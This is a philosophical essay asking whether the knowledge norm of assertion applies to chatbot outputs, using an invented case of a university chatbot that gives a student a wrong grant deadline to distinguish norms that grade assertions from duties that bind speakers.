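# Evaluative and Prescriptive Norms of Assertion for the Outputs of AI Systems

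## What is the knowledge norm of assertion, and why do chatbots raise a question about it?

The knowledge norm of assertion is the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Philosophers proposed it as an account of human speech. People can be criticized for stating things they do not know, even if they happen to be right. Chatbots now produce many statements of the same grammatical form, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to them, or what it would mean if it did.

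In an invented case, a student named Ines asks the chatbot on her university's website when applications for the travel grant close. The university runs the chatbot on a language model that it licenses from a developer. The chatbot's whole reply is "The deadline for the travel grant is 15 March." The real deadline is 1 March. None of the documents the university supplied to the chatbot gives a date for the grant. Ines applies on 10 March, and the grants office turns her down.

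The chatbot's sentence is false and unsupported, and nothing in its wording warned Ines that it was unsupported. Whether anyone did wrong is harder to say. If a clerk at the front desk had told her the same thing off the top of his head, she would complain about the clerk, who should not have said it because he did not know it. With the chatbot, the blame might belong to the software, the company that trained the model, the university, or partly to Ines herself, who did not check. Or the sentence may simply be bad, as a stopped clock is a bad clock, without anyone being to blame.

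### The rule and the case for it

An assertion is a speech act that presents a proposition as true, as in stating, claiming or affirming. The act is distinct from its content. The question "Is the deadline 15 March?" has the same content as the chatbot's line but doesn't assert it, and neither does the first half of "If the deadline is 15 March, you have two weeks". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes that this definition doesn't fully separate assertions from guesses and conjectures, which also present their content as true in some sense. A norm of assertion might separate them, since a guess can be proper even with little evidence behind it. The same entry distinguishes the surface features by which hearers recognise an assertion, such as the declarative sentence, from the deeper properties that make it one. The chatbot's line has the surface features, but philosophers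 disagree about whether it has the deeper properties.

Williamson (1996), in *Knowing and asserting*, began the current debate, and he revised the argument in his book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). He starts from a schema with a blank in it: one must assert p only if p has C, where C is some property of propositions. Then he fills the blank:

> One must: assert p only if one knows p.

The rule forbids some assertions but does not require any. Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to give it. Before Williamson, G. E. Moore and later Peter Unger held that by asserting something, a speaker represents herself as knowing it. Williamson's rule would explain why.

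Much of the evidence for the norm comes from how people respond to assertions. In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton sets out three increasingly forceful replies. "How do you know?" implicitly questions the clerk's authority, "Do you know that?" questions it openly, and "You don't know that!" rejects it. Although the clerk never mentioned knowledge, he cannot dismiss the first question by saying that he never claimed to know. The way people ask for information is further evidence. Ines can ask "When is the deadline?" or "Do you know when the deadline is?" and expect the same answer. A clerk who doesn't know can reply "I don't know" to either question, even though the first is about the grant rather than his knowledge.

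A second argument starts from a kind of sentence that Moore made famous, such as "The deadline is 15 March, but I don't know that it is." The sentence could be true, but it is absurd to say. The knowledge norm explains why. To assert the sentence properly, the speaker must know the whole sentence, and therefore both halves. She must know that the deadline is 15 March and also know that she doesn't know this. But one can know only what is true, so if she knows that she doesn't know the deadline, she doesn't know it. She would have to both know and not know the deadline, so no one could ever assert the sentence properly.

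A third argument comes from lotteries. It seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket did not win" before anyone has heard the result, no matter how many tickets there were. The statement is very probably true, but that does not seem to be enough to assert it, and the norm's defenders say this is because the speaker does not know it. Benton puts less weight on this argument because some people, including some defenders of the norm, do not share the intuition.

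The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument from challenges the least compelling of the three, because good reasons would satisfy someone who asks "How do you know?", and because "Are you sure?" is just as natural a challenge, which by the same logic would make certainty the norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports John Turri's partial answer, that "Do you know when the deadline is?" works as an opening question while "Are you certain when the deadline is?" does not. A deeper worry is that the evidence may not require a norm of assertion at all. Perhaps speakers merely represent themselves as knowing, and the ordinary moral rule against misleading people explains the rest. Benton replies that a critic has to work out such an alternative in detail, and that no rival explains the whole range of evidence with a single idea. That seems fair, but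 the evidence is better at showing that knowledge is the standard than at showing what kind of standard it is. Someone who tells the clerk "You don't know that!" identifies what his statement lacks, but leaves open whether he broke a duty by making it.

The main rivals to the knowledge norm are weaker. Under the truth norm, one must assert p only if p is true; under the belief norm, only if one believes p; and under the justified-belief norm, only if one believes p with justification.

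Suppose that the clerk had read "15 March" in the official handbook, where it was a misprint. He believes what he says and has good reason to, but it is false. He therefore complies with the belief and justified-belief norms and breaches the other two. Many philosophers find it absurd to fault him, and they count this against the knowledge norm. Williamson answers that the clerk did something impermissible but did it reasonably, so he has an excuse. Critics think this adds kinds of propriety for no good reason. If reasonable belief is enough to clear the speaker, they argue, the norm should require only reasonable belief. Benton cites experiments by Turri and Peter Blouw, which described people who broke a rule without meaning to. About half of the participants denied that the person had broken any rule. When the question was whether the person had broken it unintentionally, participants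 agreed. So the feeling that the clerk is blameless is weak evidence that he complied with every norm.

Jennifer Lackey's variant of the norm is especially relevant to machines because it doesn't require the speaker to believe what she says. It requires only that it be reasonable for her to believe it. Lackey's example is a creationist schoolteacher who tells her class, correctly and on good evidence, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it herself. If the teacher's assertion is proper, then proper assertion doesn't require belief, but it may still require a speaker who is capable of belief.

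### What makes the rule "constitutive"

Williamson proposes that the knowledge rule is constitutive of assertion, meaning that it makes assertion the practice it is, as the rules of chess do for chess. In the 1996 paper he presents this as a hypothesis to try out, by analogy with games, and declines to define "rule". His book adds that a rule is constitutive of an act only if, necessarily, it governs every performance of that act, so a speech act not governed by the knowledge rule would not be assertion. A speaker who breaks the rule, like the clerk who speaks without knowing, still makes an assertion, but a faulty one.

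Williamson's use of "constitutive" differs from an older one. In John Searle's account, long the standard one in the theory of speech acts, constitutive rules contrast with regulative rules, which govern conduct that would go on anyway, as table manners govern eating. Searle's constitutive rules work like definitions. For example, attacking the king so that no move can save it counts as checkmate. Nobody can break that rule, because a player who leaves the king a way out has simply failed to checkmate. Williamson's rule, by contrast, has the form of an order, which people can break and often do.

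*The norm of assertion* (Marsili 2019) reviews how scholars read Williamson's claim and finds that they use "constitutive" in incompatible ways, mostly without noticing. Some take the rule to be constitutive in Searle's sense, which, read literally, would mean that the clerk who does not know has not asserted anything. Williamson expressly denies this. Marsili separates two rules to resolve the confusion. The first is a definition: one asserts p if and only if, in saying p, one comes under the obligation that p must have C. The second is the obligation itself, which, unlike the definition, a speaker can break.

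Marsili also argues that even the corrected claim has little content. If any change in the rules makes a new practice, then a minor rule of football, such as the one against touching the ball twice at a free kick, is as constitutive of football as any other. Calling the norm of assertion constitutive would then mean only that it applies to assertions because they are assertions, not because of some wider code such as politeness.

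The choice of reading matters for chatbots. Suppose that asserting something means, by definition, coming under an obligation, and that a chatbot cannot have obligations. Then the line about 15 March was never an assertion, and no norm of assertion condemns it. The more closely a theory ties assertion to duty, the less easily the norm applies to a machine, which is awkward given what happened to Ines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports an objection to the analogy with games that counts against such a definition: people seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion first, and only then hold it to a standard. Ines certainly took the line as a statement of fact without first asking whether anyone had an obligation to her.

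### What kind of thing produced the sentence

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives. Given the words "The deadline for the travel grant is", it will tend to supply a date, because such sentences usually continue with one. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it responds to questions instead of extending them. A deployer such as the university adds instructions, often some documents, and a chat window. The difference between the stages may matter philosophically. According to *AI assertion*, a paper on whether such systems can perform speech acts, an entity that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to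 sanction it. Pre-trained models without fine-tuning do not meet the first condition.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, so even a true statement can be a hallucination. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. The package may well arrive on Tuesday, but the statement is still unsupported. Likewise, if the grants office had happened to choose 15 March, the answer to Ines would have been true but still a hallucination. It would have satisfied the truth norm but violated the knowledge norm, as would the answer of a clerk who guessed right and spoke as if he knew.

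The comparison with the clerk is imperfect because he is an agent, and a chatbot may not be. A thermometer is a non-agent, since it produces outputs but cannot act for reasons or answer for what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots are agents or non-agents. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives one reason to doubt that chatbots assert, which is that assertion is intentional speech and so requires full-blooded intentions. It then questions how much this matters. Even if we call the output "quasi-assertion", a reader might still gain knowledge from it, provided that a suitable state of information reliably caused the sentence. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) holds that the case for chatbot assertion deserves to be taken seriously and that the objections to it are weighty.

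Whether language models have beliefs or knowledge is also disputed. *The Polite Liar* denies that they have beliefs but still proposes to assess their outputs as claims to knowledge. But on the usual view, knowing something requires believing it, so a system without beliefs knows nothing. If the norm requires the system itself to know what it asserts, then "The capital of France is Paris" violates it just as "The deadline for the travel grant is 15 March" does, and Ines cannot use the norm to tell a good answer from a bad one.

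Answerability is no easier to attribute to a chatbot. If Ines writes back to complain, the chatbot will probably produce an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) maintain in *beyond bullshit* that a morally serious apology takes linguistic agency to perform and moral agency to matter. Whether a chatbot has either is part of the question. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility than the one we have.

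All of this makes the meaning of "must" in Williamson's rule important. He says that it expresses an obligation. Turri lists the same idea among those that theorists simply assume, namely that the rule concerns permission and that asserting without meeting its condition is impermissible. Others have treated knowledge as the mark of a successful assertion, or of asserting well, which is closer to a grade. These two readings are easy to confuse. Ball, in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, finds that one attempt to derive a version of the rule from a more basic account of assertion fails because it shifts between two senses of "must". The title of Ichikawa's 2024 article, *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, names the alternatives. A prescriptive norm governs what an agent should do, while an evaluative norm is a standard for judging a thing good or defective of its kind.

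The rule that one must assert only what one knows could be a standard for grading what is said, a duty on the speaker, or both. The difference is hard to notice with the clerk, because he can have duties and we can also grade his sentence. It is easier to see with the chatbot, because we can grade its sentence whatever the system turns out to be, but a duty needs someone to owe it.

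## How does a norm that grades an act differ from a norm that binds a person?

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars separated what ought to be from what somebody ought to do, using the example of clock chimes, which ought to strike on the quarter hour. If they strike at twenty past, something is not as it ought to be, but the chimes have not violated a duty. A claim about what somebody ought to do applies only to a person who can understand it and act on it. The two kinds of claim are connected. Because the chimes ought to strike on time, their caretaker has a reason to mend the clock, and the duty to mend it is the caretaker's.

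Judith Jarvis Thomson explained such verdicts by the kind of thing being judged. A blunt carving knife is defective as a carving knife, but saying so does not imply that the knife or its owner did something wrong. The standard depends on the kind, so bluntness is not a defect in a butter knife.

The knowledge norm of assertion has two readings that differ in the same way:

The evaluative norm is that an assertion that p is good, as an assertion, only if the speaker knows p. The prescriptive norm is that a speaker ought not to assert p unless she knows p.

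The evaluative version is about the assertion, and the prescriptive version is about the speaker. A clerk who guesses at a deadline fails by both. (Some philosophers call prescriptive norms "regulative", but they don't mean it in Searle's sense.)

Grades also differ from duties when they conflict. Ichikawa gives the example of a sweater that is warm but unflattering. If sweaters exist both to keep people warm and to make them look good, this one is good in one respect and bad in the other, and no one has to choose between the two verdicts. Someone with two conflicting duties has to choose, because she can fulfill only one.

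### The same dispute about belief

Philosophers have debated the two readings most fully for belief. Many hold that belief is subject to a norm of truth. McHugh (2012), in *The Truth Norm of Belief*, argues that any such norm must be evaluative. Greenberg and Cowie (2017), in *Is the Norm on Belief Evaluative?*, set out his case and reject it.

McHugh's evaluative norm only grades the beliefs that people have, counting true ones as good and false ones as bad. The simplest prescriptive norm requires people to believe whatever is true and not to believe whatever is false. People cannot always comply with this requirement, because some truths, such as the conjunction of all truths, are too long for anyone to believe. The norm also fails if it is raining and nobody believes that it is. Then "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" is true, so one ought to believe it, but believing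 it would make it false.

If the norm were revised to require people to believe whatever would be true once they believed it, it could require contradictory beliefs. A tennis player who would win if she believed she would win, and lose if she believed she would lose, would have to believe both that she would win and that she would lose. An evaluative norm avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to believe anything.

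Greenberg and Cowie reply that further conditions solve the problems for the prescriptive norm too. The norm can be limited to propositions that a person has some attitude towards, and it can require a belief only if the proposition is already true and would stay true once she believed it. McHugh had anticipated these repairs and objected that they make the norm too complicated to guide anyone's thinking. Greenberg and Cowie answer that a grade on its own doesn't guide anyone either. To get from "true beliefs are good" to "believe this", a person needs a further principle that connects what is good with what she ought to do. In ethics, for example, two people may agree that human welfare is what matters but disagree about whether one must produce as much of it as possible, produce enough of it, or follow the rules that would generally produce it. With a connecting principle added, the evaluative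 norm may be just as complicated as the prescriptive one.

This seems right, but it rebuts only McHugh's reasons for preferring the evaluative norm and does not show that the norm is prescriptive. The point about the connecting principle also applies to speech. If all we know is that an assertion is bad because the speaker lacked knowledge, we don't yet know whether anyone ought to have acted differently.

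McHugh's puzzles mostly do not carry over to assertion. The knowledge norm of assertion only forbids, so a speaker can always comply by keeping quiet and is never required to say something she could not believe. Anyone who wants to read the norm as only a way of grading assertions therefore needs other reasons. The two readings also differ over silence, because a speaker who keeps quiet because she doesn't know has complied with a duty but has made no assertion to grade.

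In *Fitting Belief*, McHugh later rejects both the prescriptive and the evaluative reading and treats correctness as a matter of whether an attitude fits its object, roughly as fear fits what is dangerous. Greenberg and Cowie doubt that this gives people any more guidance than a grade does. It is also unclear how far the theory would help with assertions, which are acts rather than attitudes.

### Five ways to tell a grade from a duty

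The word "should" can express either kind of norm, so it helps to have some tests.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whom the norm addresses. "You should not give out deadlines you haven't checked" addresses the clerk, while "The chimes should strike on the quarter hour" addresses nobody. A speaker may also owe a duty to another person. Ball suggests in *On the Normativity of Speech Acts* that someone who asserts without knowing arguably wrongs the hearer. He finds this missing from explanations on which speakers should assert only what they know because doing so benefits them. If Ball is right, the clerk who guesses has wronged the student who asked, as well as being careless with his own reputation.

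Another test is whether the norm presupposes ability. McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, report that the demand to believe every truth clashes with the principle that "ought" implies "can". A norm that grades can apply even where ability is missing. A clock with a snapped spring is defective precisely because it cannot strike on time. How much ability a duty requires is less clear. McHugh and Whiting reject an old argument that beliefs cannot be subject to norms because people do not choose them at will. A person who loses control for a moment may also still have the duty. We say that someone in a trance broke the rule and couldn't help it, but we don't say this of a clock.

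The third test is whether anyone could follow the norm, rather than just happen to conform to it. Norms of belief have had trouble passing this test. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that nobody can be guided by the rule that one may believe only what is true. To apply the rule to whether it is raining, a person must first find out whether it is raining, and by then she already has the belief. McHugh and Whiting describe two replies. The rule might guide people indirectly, through another rule such as "believe only what the evidence supports", or it might guide them by shaping their habits, without their consulting it.

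Norms can guide assertion more easily than belief, because a speaker can stop between believing something and saying it. The clerk can ask himself whether he knows the deadline. He may get the answer wrong, as he would if the official handbook had misprinted the date, but asking can still lead him to check or to say nothing. A grade can also affect what people do, but only if they care about getting a good one or some rule requires it.

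The last two tests concern what happens after a breach. Falling short of either kind of norm invites criticism, a judgement that something isn't up to standard. Only a breach of duty can also deserve blame, which holds a person responsible for the failure. Excuses remove blame, so they matter only where blame was possible. The clerk may be excused if the printer smudged the handbook, but a manufacturing fault that explains why a clock strikes late doesn't make it a better clock.

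Four cases show how these tests come apart. The table applies the knowledge norm in both readings.

| Case | True? | Known? | Grade | Duty | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert asserts what she knows | Yes | Yes | Good | Kept | Accept what she says |
| A doctor makes a careful diagnosis that is false | No | No | Defective | Broken, with an excuse | Correct her without blame |
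| A liar says something that happens to be true | Yes | No | Defective | Broken, without an excuse | Blame him |
| A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is in a room at 20 degrees | Yes | No | Defective, because it is right by luck | None | Repair or replace it |

If truth were the only standard, the liar's statement would meet it, even though he was trying to deceive. The stuck thermometer's reading would also meet it until the room cooled. Neither meets the knowledge norm, but only the liar did something wrong.

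Neither the doctor nor the thermometer deserves blame, but only the doctor has an excuse. She ran the right tests, and the results were misleading. If she had skipped the tests, we would blame her. No such change would make the thermometer blameworthy. It doesn't need an excuse, because it never had the duty. So the fact that nobody can blame a thing doesn't show that it has an excuse or that its output was good.

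The thermometer raises the same difficulty for the evaluative reading as a chatbot without beliefs, because neither a working thermometer nor a stuck one knows the temperature. The table avoids this by grading the stuck thermometer on how its reading came about, and a knowledge standard for mindless things would need a similar adjustment.

### Breaking a rule without deserving blame

The doctor is in the same position as the clerk who trusted a misprinted handbook, so critics of the knowledge norm will dispute her entry in the table. Williamson's reply, that such a breach is excusable, is closely related to Keith DeRose's distinction between primary and secondary propriety. An assertion is primarily proper if the speaker knows what she asserts, and secondarily proper if she reasonably thinks she knows it. The doctor's diagnosis is secondarily but not primarily proper. Conversely, someone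 may know the answer but have talked herself into thinking she is only guessing. If she states it flatly anyway, her assertion is primarily but not secondarily proper.

Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion*, give a general account of how people can break rules blamelessly. Their main example is the card game Uno, in which players must call "Uno" when they play their second-to-last card. A player who forgets has broken the rule, and the others can say "You didn't call Uno!" But there are three ways in which she might have broken it without blame:

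- A more important norm overrode the rule. Someone was going to kill her neighbour if she called "Uno".
- She had no control over what she did. Her guru had brainwashed her not to call it.
- She didn't know that she was breaking the rule, for example because nobody had ever told her about it.

Lack of control and ignorance excuse a person only if she is not to blame for them. If she had promised to stay away from the guru, or to read the rules before the game, she would have no excuse. Likewise, the doctor cannot plead ignorance if she is ignorant only because she didn't open the patient's file.

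On Kelp and Simion's account, an agent is open to criticism under a norm whenever she violates it, unless some special reason makes the criticism out of place. Whether she is blameworthy depends on all the norms that apply to her act. She is blameless if the act was permissible overall, or if she was blameless under each norm separately. A player who breaks a rule of Uno can therefore be open to criticism under that rule and still be blameless.

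Kelp and Simion give a sensible reason to criticize someone we don't blame, which is that other people may copy what they see, and criticism stops bad play from spreading. This reason applies even if the offender is not the sort of thing that could be blamed. A note reading "stuck at 20" on a thermometer protects the next user in much the same way.

Mikkel Gerken objected that appealing to excuses makes the knowledge norm too easy to defend. If its defenders can answer every counterexample by saying that the speaker broke the norm but has an excuse, then no counterexample could ever count against any norm. He also pointed out that some speakers lack the concept of knowledge, so they cannot reasonably believe that they know something and cannot have the kind of excuse Williamson describes.

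Kelp and Simion answer that their account of excuses covers action in general and was not devised to save a theory of assertion. It also covers Gerken's unsophisticated speakers, because the Uno player who has never heard of the rule has no belief about whether she is complying with it and is still blamelessly ignorant. This seems to meet Gerken's complaint that the excuse lacks a principled basis. It doesn't show that the doctor needs an excuse, because she might have complied with a weaker rule.

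Kelp and Simion give a further argument, using Williamson's example of a man who looks out of a window and says that there is snow outside, when a film crew has covered the ground with white foam. If someone tells him, "That's false! It's only foam," he can apologize or say that he didn't know, but he can't very well say "So what?" If someone tells an Uno player, "You didn't call Duo!" when she plays her third-to-last card, "So what?" is a perfectly good reply, because there is no such rule. Kelp and Simion conclude that the man did break a rule, even though he was reasonable.

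Sometimes a speaker who hears "You don't know that!" replies, "Well, okay, but there's good reason to believe it." Kelp and Simion read this reply as a retreat, because the speakers can then build on the claim that there is good reason to believe the original assertion, but not on the assertion itself. The reply could also look like a defence, which would suggest that good reason is all an assertion needs.

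Ichikawa finds a gap in the argument from "So what?", since a practice can have several rules at once. Uno has a rule about calling "Uno", but players must also match the colour or number of the top card, and it is still legitimate to complain about a mismatch. Similarly, a rule that one must have justification for what one asserts doesn't imply that "That's false!" is irrelevant, because there might be a second rule about truth. Like the argument from "How do you know?", the argument from "So what?" might also prove too much, because it seems to support a certainty norm just as well.

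The argument doesn't settle whether the norm grades or binds, either. When someone points out that the thermometer is wrong, its owner also can't dismiss the criticism. "So what?" is a bad reply because some standard applies, but that standard could be one that only grades. The apologies and excuses are better evidence of a duty, because the person who offers them treats the failure as her own. But they aren't decisive. People apologize for bumping into strangers by accident, and a speaker may apologize because she misled someone, whether or not assertion has its own rule.

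Simion explains the cases by distinguishing what is wrong from what is blameworthy. In *Reply to Simion*, Jonathan Kvanvig questions this appeal to excuses on different grounds, defending a distinction between taking back an assertion and taking back only its content. Applied to the doctor, this would mean that when she learns the truth, she takes back what she said but has no reason to take back her saying it. If he is right, the doctor's retraction is no sign that she broke a rule.

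Some defenders of the knowledge norm, as *The norm of assertion and blame* reports, argue that no norm could match blamelessness exactly, because people cannot always tell whether they meet its condition. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to do without excuses. Even a norm that required only good evidence would have this problem. A doctor might misjudge the strength of her evidence through no fault of her own, and she would then need an excuse under that weaker norm too.

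We could say that the doctor's diagnosis was a defective assertion even though she did everything she ought to have done. Epistemologists face a similar choice about someone whom a demon has deceived about nearly everything. Her beliefs are false, but she has formed them as well as anyone could. If knowledge is the standard for grading her beliefs, they can be bad beliefs while she remains justified in holding them. Treating the doctor the same way seems simpler to me than saying that she broke a duty but had an excuse, because it explains why her patient wants a correction without adding an offence that we must then forgive. But any duty on speakers would then have to require something other than knowledge, such as reasonable care.

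Some philosophers doubt that there is any purely epistemic blame, because they think our reactions to people who believe things on poor evidence lack the sting of real blame. If they are right, it makes no sense to sort these failures into blameworthy and blameless ones. Excuses could then not be used to defend the knowledge norm, and it would look much more like a norm that grades an act.

### What experiments on human speakers can settle

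Psychological experiments might show what kind of norm people apply. John Turri reports two in *The distinctive “should” of assertability* (2017). Participants read a short story, judged whether an assertion should be made, and rated its truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Their ratings of its truth were the best predictor of whether they thought it should be made. Turri concludes that the "should" of assertion differs from the "should" of morals or manners, and that truth is essential to meeting it.

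Markus Kneer reached a contrary result in four experiments published in 2018. Knowledge was a poor predictor of whether people thought a speaker should say something. A justified belief was enough, even if the statement was false. By that standard, the doctor should have given her diagnosis even though it was wrong.

Turri and Blouw's result about accidental rule-breakers could reconcile these findings. They found that people deny a rule was broken because they want to clear the person who broke it, which they call excuse validation. Kneer's participants may have done the same for speakers with justified false beliefs. But the participants may also have meant what they said, and the norm may really be weaker.

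Whichever side is right about truth, these experiments do little to separate grades from duties. "Should this assertion be made?" is ambiguous in the same way as "Should the chimes strike now?" A participant who answers no may mean that it would be a bad assertion, or that the speaker has a duty not to make it. Turri's ratings of morality and etiquette show that people aren't just applying a more familiar standard, but a special grade for assertions would produce that result as easily as a special duty would. Turri and Blouw came closer to the question of duty by asking about people who break rules. However, their stories supplied the rule, so the answers show how people think about excuses, not whether assertion has a rule that binds speakers.

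A better experiment would ask participants separately whether a false statement was a bad answer, whether the person who gave it did anything wrong, and whether she owes anyone an apology. If they often answered yes to the first question and no to the other two, they would be using knowledge or truth to grade the answer.

### Can a rule that defines a practice bind anyone?

Williamson words the knowledge rule as an order and claims that it is constitutive of assertion, but some philosophers think that constitutive rules can't be orders. Glüer and Wikforss argue that an "ought" implies that people can violate it as well as comply with it. If a rule helps determine what a word means, apparent violations may not be violations. Someone who keeps calling square tables "circular" probably means something else by the word, or isn't paying attention. McHugh and Whiting describe a related objection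 to norms of belief, that calling true beliefs correct only sorts beliefs into two groups and doesn't require anyone to do anything. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, agrees that nothing prescriptive follows from any sense in which norms constitute belief. He thinks that when people ought to believe something, it is because of moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value.

García-Carpintero, in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, accepts much of this but still thinks the norm of assertion binds speakers. He grants that we can't easily treat misuses of "circular" as forbidden moves. But the rule of assertion covers every assertion, and most assertions don't help fix the meaning of any word. When the clerk gives the wrong deadline, he uses "deadline" and "March" in their ordinary senses, so he can break the rule.

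A speaker can break a rule without being subject to it, however, so García-Carpintero distinguishes weak from strong normativity. One can define an act by the rule that speakers must perform it only if they know the proposition, a second act by the rule that the proposition must be true, and a third by the rule that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the proposition. All three acts are normative in the weak sense, because their definitions mention obligations. But at most one of the definitions can fit what people do when they make ordinary statements, and the other rules may give nobody a reason to do anything.

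He illustrates this with a game of rummy. Some players think a player may lay down only one set of matching cards in a turn, and others think she may lay down as many as she has. Each rule defines a possible game. But we can't tell from the definitions which game the people at the table are playing, or whether the woman who has just laid down two sets has cheated. A rule binds them only if it is in place among them.

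García-Carpintero holds that which rule is in force depends on how the players are disposed to act and think, especially on their dispositions to criticize, resent, feel guilty and apologize. If they all protest when a player lays down a second set, and she takes it back with an apology, the stricter rule is in force. He admits that this leaves a hard problem, because following a rule seems to require some mental attitude towards it, and if mental attitudes also have constitutive norms, the explanation threatens to lead to a regress.

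The account does show that Glüer and Wikforss are right to say a definition of assertion could set a standard for good statements without giving anyone a duty to meet it. A duty also depends on facts about the people who use the practice and what they expect of each other. For some practices these facts are simple. Once everyone else drives on the right, hardly anyone is tempted to drive on the left. García-Carpintero thinks assertion is more like promising, where people are often tempted to take advantage of others who keep to the rules. If so, the practice survives only because enough speakers respond to moral norms, and the reasons for a duty to assert only what one knows must come partly from outside the definition of assertion.

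## Where would a speaker's duty to know come from?

A definition of assertion cannot by itself give anyone a duty, so a duty to know needs another source. It might come from what assertions are for. In *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), Kelp and Simion begin with what assertion does for people, use this to work out what makes an assertion good, and then argue that speakers must assert only what they know. They have to argue for this duty because they reject Williamson's claim that nothing could be assertion unless the knowledge rule governed it.

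### The function of assertion

The theory relies on etiological functions. An etiological function is an effect whose past benefits explain why things of a certain kind still exist. The standard example is the heart, whose function is to pump blood. It meets three conditions:

- Past hearts pumped blood in our ancestors.
- Pumping blood benefited our ancestors, because it kept them alive.
- This benefit helps explain why people still have hearts, because it spread the genes for them.

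Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did our ancestors no good, so it isn't a function of the heart.

A thing's function sets a standard for judging it. Kelp (2020), in *Moral Assertion*, explains that a good heart is one disposed to pump blood when it works normally in normal conditions. Normal conditions are those that held when hearts acquired their function, such as being connected to arteries and veins, and a heart works normally if it beats at about the rate hearts did then. A healthy heart on its way to a transplant is therefore still a good heart, even though it isn't pumping blood.

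Things that people make and trade can have etiological functions too. A coffee shop's customers pay for coffee because they enjoy it, and their money gives the shop a reason to make more. Past cups gave pleasure, the pleasure benefited the customers, and this benefit explains why the shop still sells coffee. So the coffee has the function of giving pleasure. (The "ancestors" in such a case can simply be earlier rounds of the same exchange.)

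Kelp and Simion treat assertion as an exchange in which speakers produce assertions and hearers believe them in return. Hearers go on believing because assertions have given them useful knowledge, and speakers go on asserting because hearers believe them. On this account, the function of assertion is to generate knowledge in hearers. As far as knowledge is concerned, they count an assertion as good if and only if it is disposed to give its hearers knowledge of what it states when it functions normally in normal conditions.

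Kelp and Simion's standard depends on what the assertion can do for the hearer, whereas the simplest evaluative reading of the knowledge norm depends on what the speaker knows. The two usually give the same result, but not for Lackey's creationist teacher, who correctly tells her class about evolution without believing it. Her pupils can learn from her, so her assertion is good by Kelp and Simion's standard even though she doesn't know what she asserts. Kelp compares such speakers to a barista who wrongly ignores the shop's procedure but still makes an excellent cup of coffee. Kelp suggests that when people find assertions like the teacher's acceptable, they are noticing that the assertion is good and overlooking that the speaker broke a rule.

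This kind of grade also suits machines better, because it doesn't require the speaker to know anything. Even if chatbots know nothing, a chatbot's statement that Paris is the capital of France might pass while a grant deadline it made up fails.

On another view, held by Graham (2019) in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, the function of assertion is to produce true beliefs in hearers. Graham builds on C. A. J. Coady's thought experiment about Martians whose reports to one another are always false. The Martians would soon have no reason to believe these reports, and once nobody believed them, there would be no point in making them. Graham points out that although this shows that not every report can be false, it doesn't show that most are true. But it does show that speakers can't keep influencing hearers unless hearers benefit from listening, and Graham thinks the benefit is true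 information.

Greco (2023), reviewing Kelp and Simion's book *Sharing Knowledge*, objects to their claim that the function of assertion is to "generate" knowledge. Because Kelp and Simion themselves say that hearers nearly always gain knowledge from speakers who already have it, Greco infers that the function should be to transmit knowledge. If "generate" just means that the hearer ends up knowing something new to her, the objection is partly about words. But the choice affects which assertions are good. Nobody can transmit knowledge she doesn't have, so if the function were transmission, neither the creationist teacher's assertion nor the statement of a machine that knows nothing could fulfil it.

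### From a good assertion to a duty

So far there is only a standard for assertions. To get a rule for speakers, Kelp and Simion describe three features that a kind of product may have:

- Reliability: it matters that products of the kind fulfil their function reliably.
- Variation: there are several ways of making them, and some ways are more reliable than others.
- Humanity: the producers are human agents who are averse to criticism.

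Where all three hold, they argue, it makes sense to regulate production with rules that help the products fulfil their function reliably. In a coffee shop, for example, customers want good coffee every time, a barista can make it carefully or carelessly, and baristas don't like complaints. A rule about how to make the coffee gives customers and managers grounds to complain when a barista breaks it, and baristas follow the rule to avoid complaints.

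Assertion has the same features. Students need to be able to learn deadlines from the clerk at the front desk. He can check the handbook or say the first date that comes to mind, and he would rather not be criticized by students. Kelp and Simion give two reasons for choosing the knowledge rule. First, hearers rarely gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, so assertions made without knowledge usually fail. Second, when someone objects "You don't know that!", other hearers are less likely to believe the speaker, which helps them avoid beliefs that would probably not have been knowledge.

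The three conditions imply something about chatbots that Kelp and Simion don't claim when setting them out. A chatbot meets the first two. It matters to Ines, the student who missed her grant deadline, whether the chatbot's answers reliably give her knowledge. There are also better and worse ways of producing the answers, since the university can supply a document with the date in it or leave the model to complete the sentence with whatever date seems likely. But the chatbot fails the third condition, Humanity, because it isn't human and complaints don't bother it, unless its training somehow stands in for an aversion to criticism. So the derivation supports grading the answer "15 March" as bad, because it had no disposition to give Ines knowledge, but it doesn't show that the chatbot had a duty to keep quiet.

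One might object that some people are also indifferent to criticism. A shameless clerk who enjoys annoying students surely still has a duty to know. The best answer is that Humanity describes the producers of assertions in general. A rule for front-desk clerks makes sense because most clerks care what people think of them, and once we have the rule, we can apply it to the exception. The same reasoning may not cover chatbots as further exceptions, because the shameless clerk can understand the rule and could follow it if he chose to, while chatbots may be unable to do either.

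The argument also leaves a gap in the human case. Even a sensible rule binds people only if it is in force among them, as with García-Carpintero's rummy players. To show that speakers have a duty, Kelp and Simion need evidence that people hold one another to the knowledge rule, which their earlier arguments about criticism, apology and excuses are meant to supply. If those arguments work, the derivation from function explains why people would have such a rule.

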